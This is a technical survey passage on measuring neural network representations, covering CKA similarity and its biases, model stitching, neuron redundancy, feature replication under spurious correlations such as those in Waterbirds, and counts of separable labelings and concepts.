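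### Similar representations with different predictions

According to a 2022 hypothesis, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks learn very similar representations, regardless of architecture or random seed. The main evidence was high CKA similarity between such networks on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with three more similarity indices and two more datasets.

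On ImageNet, all four similarity indices rose with robustness, so the finding wasn't specific to CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the only index that rose was the one that measures how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

Even on ImageNet, pairs of networks agreed less often on the class of an image as robustness increased. Among the most robust networks, the three indices that compare whole representations showed greater similarity on images that the two networks classified differently than on images that they classified the same way.

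Most of the disagreement came from the heads. Klabunde and colleagues replaced them with new linear heads trained on the frozen representations. The new heads agreed with each other more often than the original ones did, even though they were less accurate, which normally lowers agreement. Two models can therefore have a high similarity score at the penultimate layer even if their heads rely on different features. However, the experiments concerned adversarial robustness and did not test what happens when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

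### The same two networks on other images

Similarity also depends on the inputs. Suppose one network represents only the background, s, and another only the bird, c. Their CKA is 0 on balanced data but 0.81, the square of the correlation between s and c, on data where background and bird agree 95% of the time. Two networks with no feature in common would therefore look very similar on images like those in the Waterbirds training set.

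Natural photographs have the same problem, since a dog's fur and ears usually appear together. Klabunde and colleagues addressed it with inverted images. They altered a photograph of another class until one network represented it almost the same way as the target image, which adds mainly the features this network uses. If a second network relies on other features, its representations of the altered image and the target should differ. On these images, similarity between networks did rise with robustness on all three datasets.

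*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured how consistent similarity scores are across datasets. It computed CKA for all pairs of 64 pretrained vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs by similarity was fairly stable, but the correlation varied a lot depending on the datasets and models.

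The training objective had the most effect on how well similarities carried over between datasets. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best, and those involving models trained on class labels carried over worst, particularly when the other model had learned from images with captions. Architecture made little difference and model size only somewhat more. The paper suggests that models trained on labels or captions fit their features to the categories in their training data, and that these features may not suit images from other domains. Since most studies of Waterbirds and CelebA start from networks trained on ImageNet labels, a similarity score measured on ImageNet may be a poor guide to similarity on those datasets.

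The paper also compared similarity with the difference in the two models' accuracy. On datasets covering a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy also tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Low similarity therefore doesn't show that either network is missing something it needs, because the two may have found different features that are equally good for the task. Joining them would be worthwhile only if they had found such different features.

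### Few images and many dimensions

With too few inputs, CKA is high even for unrelated representations. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a CKA of 0.976 between two independent sets of 200 random vectors of 8,192 entries each.

This happens because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so in each set a vector's dot product with itself is far larger than its dot product with any other vector. Both tables of dot products therefore have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them similar. For d independent coordinates of equal variance and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 and 532 balanced images, the score would be about 0.79.

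Real representations have less even variances, so the participation ratio replaces d in this approximation. A ratio of 64 would give a baseline of about 0.11. The bias is therefore largest for the most spread-out representations, which spectral measures rate as most diverse. Noise can also raise the score. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a language model's representations increased ordinary CKA, as did shuffling the pairing between inputs.

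As with the participation ratio, one remedy is to leave out the terms that compare an input with itself. The resulting debiased CKA was only 0.001 for Tang and colleagues' random vectors. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance can be entirely unbiased. For small samples, it recommends an unnormalised distance that does have an unbiased estimator. Without normalisation, however, the distance depends on how large each network's activations are.

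Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any index. They shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each image's vector in one network is compared with a random image's vector in the other, and recompute the score 200 times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

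or zero if the original score is below τ.

Calibrating the similarity indices weakened some of the evidence that image models and language models develop more similar representations as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence arose because larger models have wider layers and more layers from which to pick the best match. For an index based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The representations therefore increasingly matched in which items were close to each other, but there was little evidence that they matched in their overall arrangement.

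Even corrected scores should be compared with a baseline. Tang and colleagues computed debiased CKA between seven language models, none derived from another, and got values from 0.61 to 0.80. With the same architectures and random weights, the average was 0.46. A score of 0.5 between two trained models may therefore have little to do with what they learned. None of these corrections changes the 0.99999 for A and B, because that is the value for the whole distribution.

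### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connect the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver. Both stay frozen, and only a simple layer between them, usually linear, is trained on the task. The result is the stitching penalty:

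penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the original receiver

Bansal and colleagues see several advantages of stitching over CKA. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but the stitching layer can ignore them. The stitching penalty is in units of error, so a value of 3% has a clear meaning, unlike the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9. Stitching is also directional, so it can show that one representation is better than another and not merely different. For example, a representation learned from more data can improve a weaker receiver.

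In their experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed could be stitched together with at most 3% more error, even where CKA was close to 0. Stitching self-supervised and supervised networks together added at most 5%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The increase was large when the network supplying the representations was untrained, so the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself. These results are further evidence against reading low CKA as a sign that networks have learned different useful features.

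However, successful stitching doesn't show that two networks have the same features. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could stitch a late layer of one small ResNet to a much earlier layer of another and get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer had found some other input that produced the right answers, instead of reproducing the receiving layer's normal input.

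Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) confirmed that this can happen in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained a receiver to recognise the digit regardless of colour, and a sender to recognise the colour regardless of the digit. They then trained the stitching layer on images in which every digit had its own colour. At all five layers they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

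The sender might still have passed on some information about the digits' shapes, so they next used a sender that had only ever processed plain coloured images, without digits. They stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits, with the colours now standing for the ten classes. The receiver's accuracy on its own task was 99.0%, and the stitched network reached 100%. Even random noise worked, as long as it formed ten clusters. The stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class, whatever the cluster originally stood for.

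*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes this to standard stitching not accounting for which input changes each network ignores. It also argues that training the stitching layer only to produce the right outputs is too lenient, while training it to reproduce the receiver's usual activations exactly is too strict, because later layers may not use all of them. It instead proposes training the stitched network to match the receiver's processing from the stitch up to the penultimate layer.

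At the penultimate layer, only the receiver's head comes after the stitch. The stitch and the head are both linear, so together they form a linear classifier on the sender's representation, and stitching becomes a linear probe for the label. Like any probe, it can succeed on correlated data by using only the background. On group-balanced data, stitching is essentially last-layer retraining.

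## Redundancy among neurons and repeated features

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for two properties of a network. One is that many neurons carry the same information, so most can be removed without hurting a probe's performance. The other is that several different features each suffice to predict the label, such as a bird's beak and the scenery behind it. Having several such features can protect a model when one of them stops predicting the label, but many copies of a single feature can make it more vulnerable, because they lead the head to rely more on that feature.

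### Deleting correlated neurons

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for repeated neurons in two language models, BERT and XLNet. Each has 9,984 neurons, counting 768 in each of 13 layers. The test works as follows:

1. Run about 44,000 words of text through the model and record every neuron's activation for each word.
2. Compute the correlation r between every two neurons and treat 1 − |r| as the distance between them.
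3. Group the neurons into clusters, merging two clusters if the average distance between their neurons is below a threshold.
4. Keep one random neuron from each cluster, train classifiers on the neurons that remain, and compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on all the neurons.

At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy on eleven language tasks.

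This doesn't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons are copies, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, at which one neuron explains only 9% of another's variance. The remaining neurons may jointly reproduce what the deleted ones did, or the eleven tasks may never have required it. The test can't distinguish these cases, and Dalvi and colleagues explicitly count neurons that are irrelevant to a task as redundant for it.

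Pooling neurons across layers also affects the figure. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from only one layer or from adjacent layers, so some of the repetition is between one layer and the next. A head that reads only the penultimate layer cannot use copies in earlier layers.

Dalvi and colleagues also used task labels to pick the most useful neurons. Ten of BERT's neurons were enough to judge whether two questions mean the same thing with at least 97% of the accuracy achieved using all neurons, while dividing sentences into phrases required 750 neurons. However, they had already fine-tuned BERT on the question task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

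### Probing random subsets

If information is spread evenly through a layer, no careful selection is necessary. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, picked neurons at random from the penultimate layers of image networks and trained a linear probe on each subset. With 20% of the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy with the full layer. Different random picks gave nearly the same result, which is why they call the redundancy diffused. Their measure is

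diffused redundancy = 1 − f / N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size at which the average accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. The table converts their scores for a fraction of 90% into approximate numbers of neurons. (They tried only some subset sizes, with five random picks of each.)

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
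|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet-50 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

The same ResNet-50 layer has a diffused redundancy of 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Flowers and CIFAR-100 need more neurons because they have about a hundred classes each. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since Pets has 37 classes and needs no more neurons than CIFAR-10, which has 10. These networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, so telling pets apart is close to their original task. Deleting neurons seems to reduce accuracy most when the new task differs from the original one, which is when people hope a rich representation will help.

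Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with three other ways of reducing the ResNet-50 layer to k dimensions:

- The top k principal components gave better accuracy than k random neurons when k was below about 20% of the layer, and about the same accuracy above that.
- The bottom k components did much worse than random neurons.
- Random projections, in which each new coordinate is a random mixture of all the neurons, also did much worse.

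A large enough random subset therefore captures roughly as much useful variation as the k directions with the most variance. This explains why so many different subsets work, but it also means the test mainly detects strong features. A weak feature that only a few neurons carry would often be missing from a random subset, and the probe's accuracy would drop only if the task needed that feature.

As Nanda and colleagues deleted neurons, accuracy also fell much more for a few classes than for the rest, and the probe assigned the same few labels to more and more images. Average accuracy hides this, just as it hides failures on small groups in Waterbirds. A subset of neurons that keeps 90% of the average accuracy might keep far less of the worst-group accuracy.

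Adversarial training unexpectedly made networks more redundant. Dropout and a penalty on correlations between neurons made almost no difference, although both discourage neurons from depending on one another. Redundancy also depended heavily on the layer's width. In a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in its penultimate layer, probes needed over 90% of them.

### Copies that average out noise

Extra neurons can improve predictions even if they add no new feature. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) deleted random neurons from the last hidden layer and tested the rest without retraining. Above a critical size, a random group of neurons still classified nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map from the group could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, with errors that looked like independent noise.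 The critical size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd digits from even ones, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

Doimo and colleagues call such groups clones. Adding more clones reduces the test error, much as repeating a measurement reduces its error. The gap between a group's error and that of a large ensemble of networks is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the number of neurons halves the gap. Noisy copies are therefore not fully redundant, as in the earlier example where a second noisy copy of the label lowered the squared error from 1/2 to 1/3. But each additional copy helps less. With n copies in that example, the error is 1/(n + 1), so the twentieth copy lowers it only from 0.050 to 0.048.

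The clones appeared only in wide networks that had trained with weight decay until they made no training errors. Weight decay may be part of the reason, because it penalizes squared weights. Replacing a head's weight of 1 on one neuron with weights of 1/3 on each of three copies reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 1/3, although the copies' incoming weights add to the penalty. *Shannon observables* (2025) found a similar trend in a classifier of handwritten digits, where information about the digit generally became more redundant and less dependent on particular neurons during training.

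### Later tests on text

Two studies from 2025 repeated the deletion test on text embeddings, the vectors that language models produce for searching and sorting documents. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six models on 26 tasks. Deleting a random half of the entries usually lowered performance by less than 10%. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few entries and found that keeping random ones worked about as well. Two of the models they tested lost little classification accuracy with 8 of about 4,000 entries. Most of these classification tasks have only two classes, so a few directions can be enough. Performance fell more steadily on tasks that involved finding relevant documents or judging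 how similar two sentences were.

The two studies disagree about what causes this robustness. Tsukagoshi and Sasano link it to low intrinsic dimension. The models they tested take an instruction along with the text. In one model, the same Wikipedia passages had an intrinsic dimension of about 11 with a clustering instruction and 32 with a search-query instruction, so redundancy changed with the instruction alone.

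Takeshita and colleagues saved copies of two models during training, as the correlations between entries weakened. Deleting half of the entries did about equal harm in every copy, so correlated entries don't seem to explain the result. They propose instead that many entries lower performance, because deleting a single entry often raised the score, as it did for 430 of 1,024 entries in one model. But each deletion changed the average score by less than a thousandth, and if most entries have almost no effect, many of these changes will be positive by chance.

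They also deleted half of the final representation in two language models that generate text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without retraining. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 70.9%. On grade-school maths problems, it fell from 76.6% to between 1% and 5%, depending on which half they deleted. Llama's accuracy on the same maths problems fell from 76.4% to about 1%.

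On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, both models scored exactly 50.07% whichever half of the representation was removed, compared with 50.1% and 51.9% for the full models. Declaring every question unanswerable would give the same score, because 50.07% of the test's questions are unanswerable. The shortened representations may therefore have been useless for this task, even though the ratio of the shortened to the full score suggests almost complete redundancy.

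### Several features that predict the same label

Natural images often contain many separate clues to the label. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The bands ranged from coarse patches of light and dark to fine texture. Networks trained on any one of these bands reached more than 60% accuracy. One trained on a band of fine detail reached 65%, although people could not recognise the images.

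This kind of redundancy, unlike copies of a neuron, can protect a model when one feature is misleading. If the background in a bird photograph is misleading, twenty neurons that encode the background are all misleading, but the beak still indicates the right answer. A head that gives equal weight to beak, feet and background will be right even if one of the three points to the wrong class. If the head ignores the beak, a new head can still use it, as long as the representation contains it.

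The protection the current head gives depends on its weights and on how the feature fails. Suppose the head outputs w_s s + w_c c, where s is the background, c is the type of bird, and both weights are positive. If the background goes blank (s = 0), the head still predicts the right class. If the background indicates the wrong class, the head predicts the right one only when w_c is larger than w_s.

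Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such weights. Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete ImageNet photographs and then removed the coarse patterns from the test images. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, although a network trained on the remaining fine detail can classify the images. The filtered images' strange appearance may explain some of the failure, but the network clearly couldn't use the fine detail when the coarse patterns were missing.

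The representation may also lack the alternative feature. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues that if simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network can effectively forget the rest. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can make the harder of two equally predictive features less decodable.

### The feature replication hypothesis

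*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery et al., 2022) proposes the feature replication hypothesis to explain why a network can learn a complex feature and still not rely on it. The hypothesis is that training produces many copies of simple features and few of complex ones, and the head then relies mostly on the features with the most copies.

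Addepalli and colleagues' main evidence comes from a small network trained to tell handwritten ones from fives. In the training images, the ones were on shades of red and the fives on shades of green. They called a neuron a colour neuron if its correlation with colour was above 90%, and defined shape neurons the same way. Of the 32 neurons in the penultimate layer, 26 were colour neurons and 4 were shape neurons. The network's accuracy was 99.9% on images like the training set and 59.1% when the colours were random.

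They also prove that repeating a feature increases its influence on the linear classifier with the widest gap between the classes. Suppose two features are equally informative, with equal and independent noise, and the representation contains d copies of one and a single copy of the other. The classifier gives each coordinate the same weight, 2/(d + 1), so the copied feature has d times as much total weight as the other. With five copies, the totals are 1.67 and 0.33.

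To counteract this, Addepalli and colleagues retrained the head while also requiring that a second model could reconstruct the representation from the head's output. This makes the head less likely to lose the rarer features. Accuracy with random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%. The representation was unchanged, with 26 colour neurons and 4 shape neurons, so counting copies would not have predicted the improvement.

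Another of their experiments shows that copies are only part of the problem. Each input paired a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit, and both indicated the label. Separate extractors processed the two images, and one head took both outputs. When the digit's vector was replaced with an average one, accuracy was 51.9%. A new head fitted on pairs with shuffled digits reached 65.1%, and a network trained on such pairs from the start reached 88.5%. The old head thus accounted for about 13 points of the shortfall, and the extractor's poorer photograph features for another 23.

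### The smallest head that fits

The representation A = (s, s, s, 0.1c) from earlier is simple enough to calculate the effect of copies exactly. Suppose that the background s and the type of bird c both equal the label y throughout training. Every training vector is then y times v, where v = (1, 1, 1, 0.1). Among the heads that output exactly y, the minimum-norm head is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights:

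minimise ‖w‖² subject to w · v = 1

Any part of w at right angles to v would make the weights larger without changing the output, so the solution points along v:

w = v / ‖v‖² = (1, 1, 1, 0.1) / 3.01

Gradient descent starting from weights of zero moves in this direction too, because every update is a multiple of v. On a new image the head outputs

w · A = (3s + 0.01c) / 3.01 ≈ 0.997s + 0.003c

In training, the background feature s supplies 99.7% of the minimum-norm head's output. When s conflicts with the bird feature c, the output takes the sign of s, so the head misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. A head could still decode c perfectly, but using c alone would require a weight of 10 and so a squared norm of 100, compared with 0.33 for the minimum-norm head.

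Changing the number of copies and their size separately shows what each contributes:

| Representation | Share of output from s in training | Prediction when s and c conflict |
|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | 50% | tie |
| (s, s, s, c) | 75% | wrong |
| (s, 0.1c) | 99.0% | wrong |
| (s, s, s, 0.1c) | 99.7% | wrong |
| (1.73s, 0.1c) | 99.7% | wrong |
| (s, c, c, c) | 25% | right |

In each row, the share of the output that comes from s equals the strength of s on balanced data, which is its share of the variance. Three copies have the same effect as one coordinate that is √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large, so counting neurons without measuring their activations can miss the problem. The last row shows that copies of the core feature help.

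Holstege and colleagues show that whitening removes the widest-gap classifier's preference for high-variance directions. Whitening can't help A here, because s and c never differ in training and all the variance lies along a single line. It can work only if s and c conflict in at least some training examples.

### What is repeated, and on which data

The redundancy scores also depend on the data. The next table shows three of them for A, first on training data where s = c = y and then on balanced data with the type of bird as the label. Redundant information here means the information about the label that can be obtained from either s or c alone. Ramesh and colleagues take it to be the smaller of the amounts that s and c each provide.

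| Measure | Training data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of correlated neurons | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant information in s and c | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Diffused redundancy at 90% of full accuracy | 0.75 | 0 |

On the training data, any single neuron predicts the label perfectly, so three of the four seem redundant. On balanced data, a subset without the last neuron has only 50% accuracy. Random subsets of three neurons include the last neuron three-quarters of the time and average 87.5% accuracy, so all four are needed to reach the 90% threshold. A's three background neurons are still identical, even though its measured redundancy is zero.

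Anyone reporting a redundancy score therefore has to specify whether neurons or predictive features are repeated, and on which distribution. Compressing A by clustering its neurons on the training data and keeping one at random would have a 75% chance of deleting the only neuron that encodes the bird.

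## Counting separable concepts

If we don't count copies, the representation A = (s, s, s, 0.1c), where s is the background and c is the type of bird, contains two features. We don't know the features of a real network in advance, so researchers instead count the ways a linear classifier can divide the inputs, the named concepts the network encodes, or the directions in a dictionary learned from its activations. Each count depends on the researcher's choices.

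### Labelings that a linear classifier can separate

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four groups in Waterbirds "yes" or "no". One picks out the waterbirds, another the water backgrounds, and another only the waterbirds on land. In A, the four groups lie at the corners of a rectangle, and a linear classifier can produce 14 of the 16 labelings. The other two give each diagonal pair of corners its own label, and correspond to the product s × c and its negative. In B = (s, s, s), groups with the same background coincide, so only four labelings are possible: all yes, all no, and one for each background.

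Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem gives the general formula, which Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, apply to image networks. Take n points and a linear classifier with d weights, counting the constant term as a weight. If the points are in general position, the number of separable labelings is

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

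Points are in general position if any d or fewer of them are linearly independent once each has an extra coordinate of 1 for the constant term. The groups in A vary along two directions, so d = 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Four distinct points on a line would have d = 2 and eight separable labelings. B has only four separable labelings because its points coincide in pairs and so aren't in general position.

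Neuroscientists use such counts to describe brain activity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. The pictures and the type of memory test made 24 conditions, which allow 2²⁴ binary labelings. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear classifier could produce, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The dimensionality reached its maximum of 24 when they added enough simulated neurons, resampled from the recordings. It was less than 8 for artificial neurons that each responded to a single aspect of the task. The dimensionality was also lower on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes.

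*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines shattering dimensionality a little differently, as the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all the ways to split the conditions into two equal halves. Eight conditions can be split in 35 ways, and *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* also uses these 35 splits to track how activity changes as monkeys learn. Four groups can be split in only three ways: by background, by bird, and by the product of the two labels.

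Bernardi and colleagues also measured whether a decoder fitted on some conditions works on others. For Waterbirds, this could mean fitting a probe for bird type only on land backgrounds and testing it on water backgrounds. The table gives both scores for squared-error probes with a slight penalty on large weights, fitted with unlimited data. It includes C = (s, n₁, …, n₆₃), where the n's are noise.

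| Representation | Separable labelings of the groups | Average accuracy over the three splits | Bird accuracy on water after fitting on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 83% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| One neuron for each group | 16 | 100% | 50% |
| (s, c, 0.5 × s × c) | 16 | 100% | 100% |

The representation with one neuron for each group has the highest possible count. But the neurons that tell the birds apart on land don't activate on water, so a probe fitted on land can't tell them apart there. A has a lower count and passes the test perfectly. The last row shows that a representation can score well on both, and Bernardi and colleagues found this combination in the monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. We therefore can't tell from the number of separable labelings whether a head fitted on some groups will work on the others, which is what matters when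 group-balanced data are unavailable.

### Few images in many dimensions

So far each group has been a single point. If we counted labelings of individual images, we would learn little beyond the width of the layer. A linear classifier on the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 representation has 2,049 weights, including the bias. When the number of points n is no larger than the number of weights, Cover's formula gives 2ⁿ separable labelings, which is all of them. The classifier could therefore fit any labeling of the 532 balanced Waterbirds images, even a random one, if their vectors are in general position.

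The share of separable labelings falls sharply as n passes 2d. It equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when n = 2d. With 64 directions and a constant term (d = 65), a linear classifier can separate over 99% of the labelings of 100 points, half of those of 130 points and fewer than 1% of those of 160.

A useful count therefore requires testing each probe on new images, where a probe that has only fitted the noise in C will be right about half the time. Rigotti et al. and Bernardi et al. both tested their decoders on held-out trials for this reason. Correlated features are still a problem with held-out images, and they require the balanced probe data described earlier.

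### Separating whole classes

We can also rule out accidental separations by requiring the classifier to treat all images of a class alike. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use "manifold" for the set of all vectors that a network produces for one class, such as images of a dog at every angle and size. A separating hyperplane must have each manifold entirely on one side. Manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can, with high probability, separate P randomly labeled manifolds in an N-dimensional space.

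Chung and colleagues derive limits on the capacity from two extreme cases:

- If each manifold shrinks to a point, Cover's theorem applies and the capacity is 2.
- If each manifold grows to fill a D-dimensional flat space, the classifier's weights must be at right angles to all PD directions of variation. That leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate P points, so P can be at most 2(N − PD), which gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D).

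With 2,048 dimensions, the maximum number of separable classes is 4,096 if each class is a point and about 195 if each fills ten dimensions. Real manifolds fall between these limits. Their capacity depends mostly on their anchor points, which are the points of each manifold that touch the separating plane as the other manifolds vary.

The GLUE measures (short for "geometry linked to untangling efficiency") build on this theory. Chou and colleagues project the representation onto randomly chosen subspaces and define N_crit as the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes remain linearly separable at least half the time. The capacity is then P/N_crit, and the theory gives

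N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

The effective dimension D_eff measures how many directions the images of a class vary in, with more weight on the points that matter for separating classes. The effective radius R_eff is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the class centres from the origin. Chou and colleagues described it as a noise-to-signal ratio in their earlier work on lazy and rich training. The effective utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1, and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate. For D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9, the capacity is 0.18 classes per dimension, and halving the radius raises it to 0.45.

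*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeats a check of such estimates on artificial manifolds with known dimension and radius, and the estimates follow the true values. Across the ImageNet classifiers for which Chou and colleagues list values, effective dimension ranges from 6.5 to 13.1 and utility from 0.89 to 0.96.

N_crit depends on a feature's strength, unlike the number of separable labelings. If we project A onto one random direction, the two backgrounds remain separable 96% of the time, but the two types of bird only 3.7%. The bird types need two dimensions to be separable, although a probe on the full representation separates them perfectly.

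High capacity is also different from richness. A network can raise its capacity by discarding the backgrounds, poses and lighting that a later task might need, because classes are easier to separate when the images within each class differ in fewer ways. Chou and colleagues therefore treat a high effective dimension, which lowers capacity, as a sign that more features are in use. They propose that high effective dimension and high utility together predict transfer to new classes. Untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension, so comparing effective dimension makes sense only between networks with similar accuracy on their own task.

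### Concepts from a labelled library

Counting named concepts gives numbers that are easier to interpret. Researchers use a library of labelled images to record which concepts each neuron or direction in a representation detects. The Broden library contains 63,305 images illustrating 1,197 concepts, including scenes (street), objects (flower), parts (headboard), textures (swirly), colours and materials.

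In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) used Broden to study what distinguishes robust image networks from less robust ones. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors. It can then classify a photograph without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "an image of a lion". CLIP models trained on large collections of web images keep much more of their accuracy than ordinary classifiers when the test images change from ImageNet to sketches, artistic renderings or objects in unusual positions.

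The study covered 39 models:

- 16 robust zero-shot CLIP models with various architectures and training sets
- the same 16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which reduced their robustness
- three CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs with their original captions
- four ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet labels

The last two kinds of model typically lost more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the changed images. The three caption models are the key comparison because they were trained with CLIP's method but lacked its robustness.

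Crabbé and colleagues counted concepts as follows:

1. Decompose the weight matrix of the model's head into singular vectors. Each one is a direction in the representation that the head uses. (For a zero-shot model, the head consists of the vectors of the class names.)
2. For each concept, collect equally many images with and without it, and project their vectors onto each direction.
3. Rank the images by this projection and compute the average precision, which is 1 if all the images with the concept come first and about 0.5 if the order is random.
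4. Count the concept if its average precision is at least 0.9 for at least one direction. A concept counts once, however many directions detect it.

The robust zero-shot models encoded substantially more concepts than their fine-tuned versions or the ordinary classifiers. Two of the three caption models also encoded many concepts but weren't robust, so a high count doesn't necessarily indicate robustness. One of these two had trained with the photographs' titles, and the other with titles and descriptions. The third, which had trained with tags as well, encoded barely more concepts than an ordinary ResNet-50. Crabbé and colleagues concluded that the count has more to do with the kind of text used in training than with robustness. The pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

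This is a clear counterexample to the idea that encoding more concepts is enough for robustness. The evidence that the text is responsible is weaker, since it comes from three models with one architecture. The study also didn't test what happens when spurious correlations break, as they do in Waterbirds. The robustness itself depends on which image collection the comparison starts from. Crabbé and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP models were not significantly more robust than others when the comparison started from a collection other than ImageNet.

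The models shared many of their concepts. In the OpenAI models, the zero-shot, fine-tuned and ordinary versions of an architecture shared between 237 and 516 concepts, while between 77 and 105 appeared only in the zero-shot version. The number of directions is a poor estimate of the number of concepts, because the average direction in a zero-shot model detected between 3 and 16 concepts.

Many of the robust models had outlier features, which are entries of the representation far larger than the rest, and none of the non-robust models did. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme. Both kurtosis and robustness fell when they fine-tuned the models on ImageNet. They suggest that large and varied training data cause both the outliers and the robustness. If so, adding outliers to a network would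 not make it more robust.

In the robust models, the most important directions mostly encoded textures, such as "meshed" and "perforated". After fine-tuning, they encoded more specific things, such as "tennis court" and "flight of stairs". Two models with the same number of concepts can therefore encode very different ones, and worst-group accuracy depends on whether those concepts include the core feature.

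### Neurons, directions and library images

The choice of directions can change the number of concepts counted even if the information stays the same. Suppose two neurons hold s and c. Both features have an average precision of 1, so the count is two. If we rotate the representation so that the neurons hold (s + c)/√2 and (s − c)/√2, a linear probe still recovers both features perfectly. But no single neuron now has an average precision above 0.83 for either feature, so the count at a threshold of 0.9 is zero.

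Crabbé and colleagues avoid this problem by using the directions of the head, which rotate with the representation. But the count then depends on the head, so fitting a new head can change the count even when the representation stays the same.

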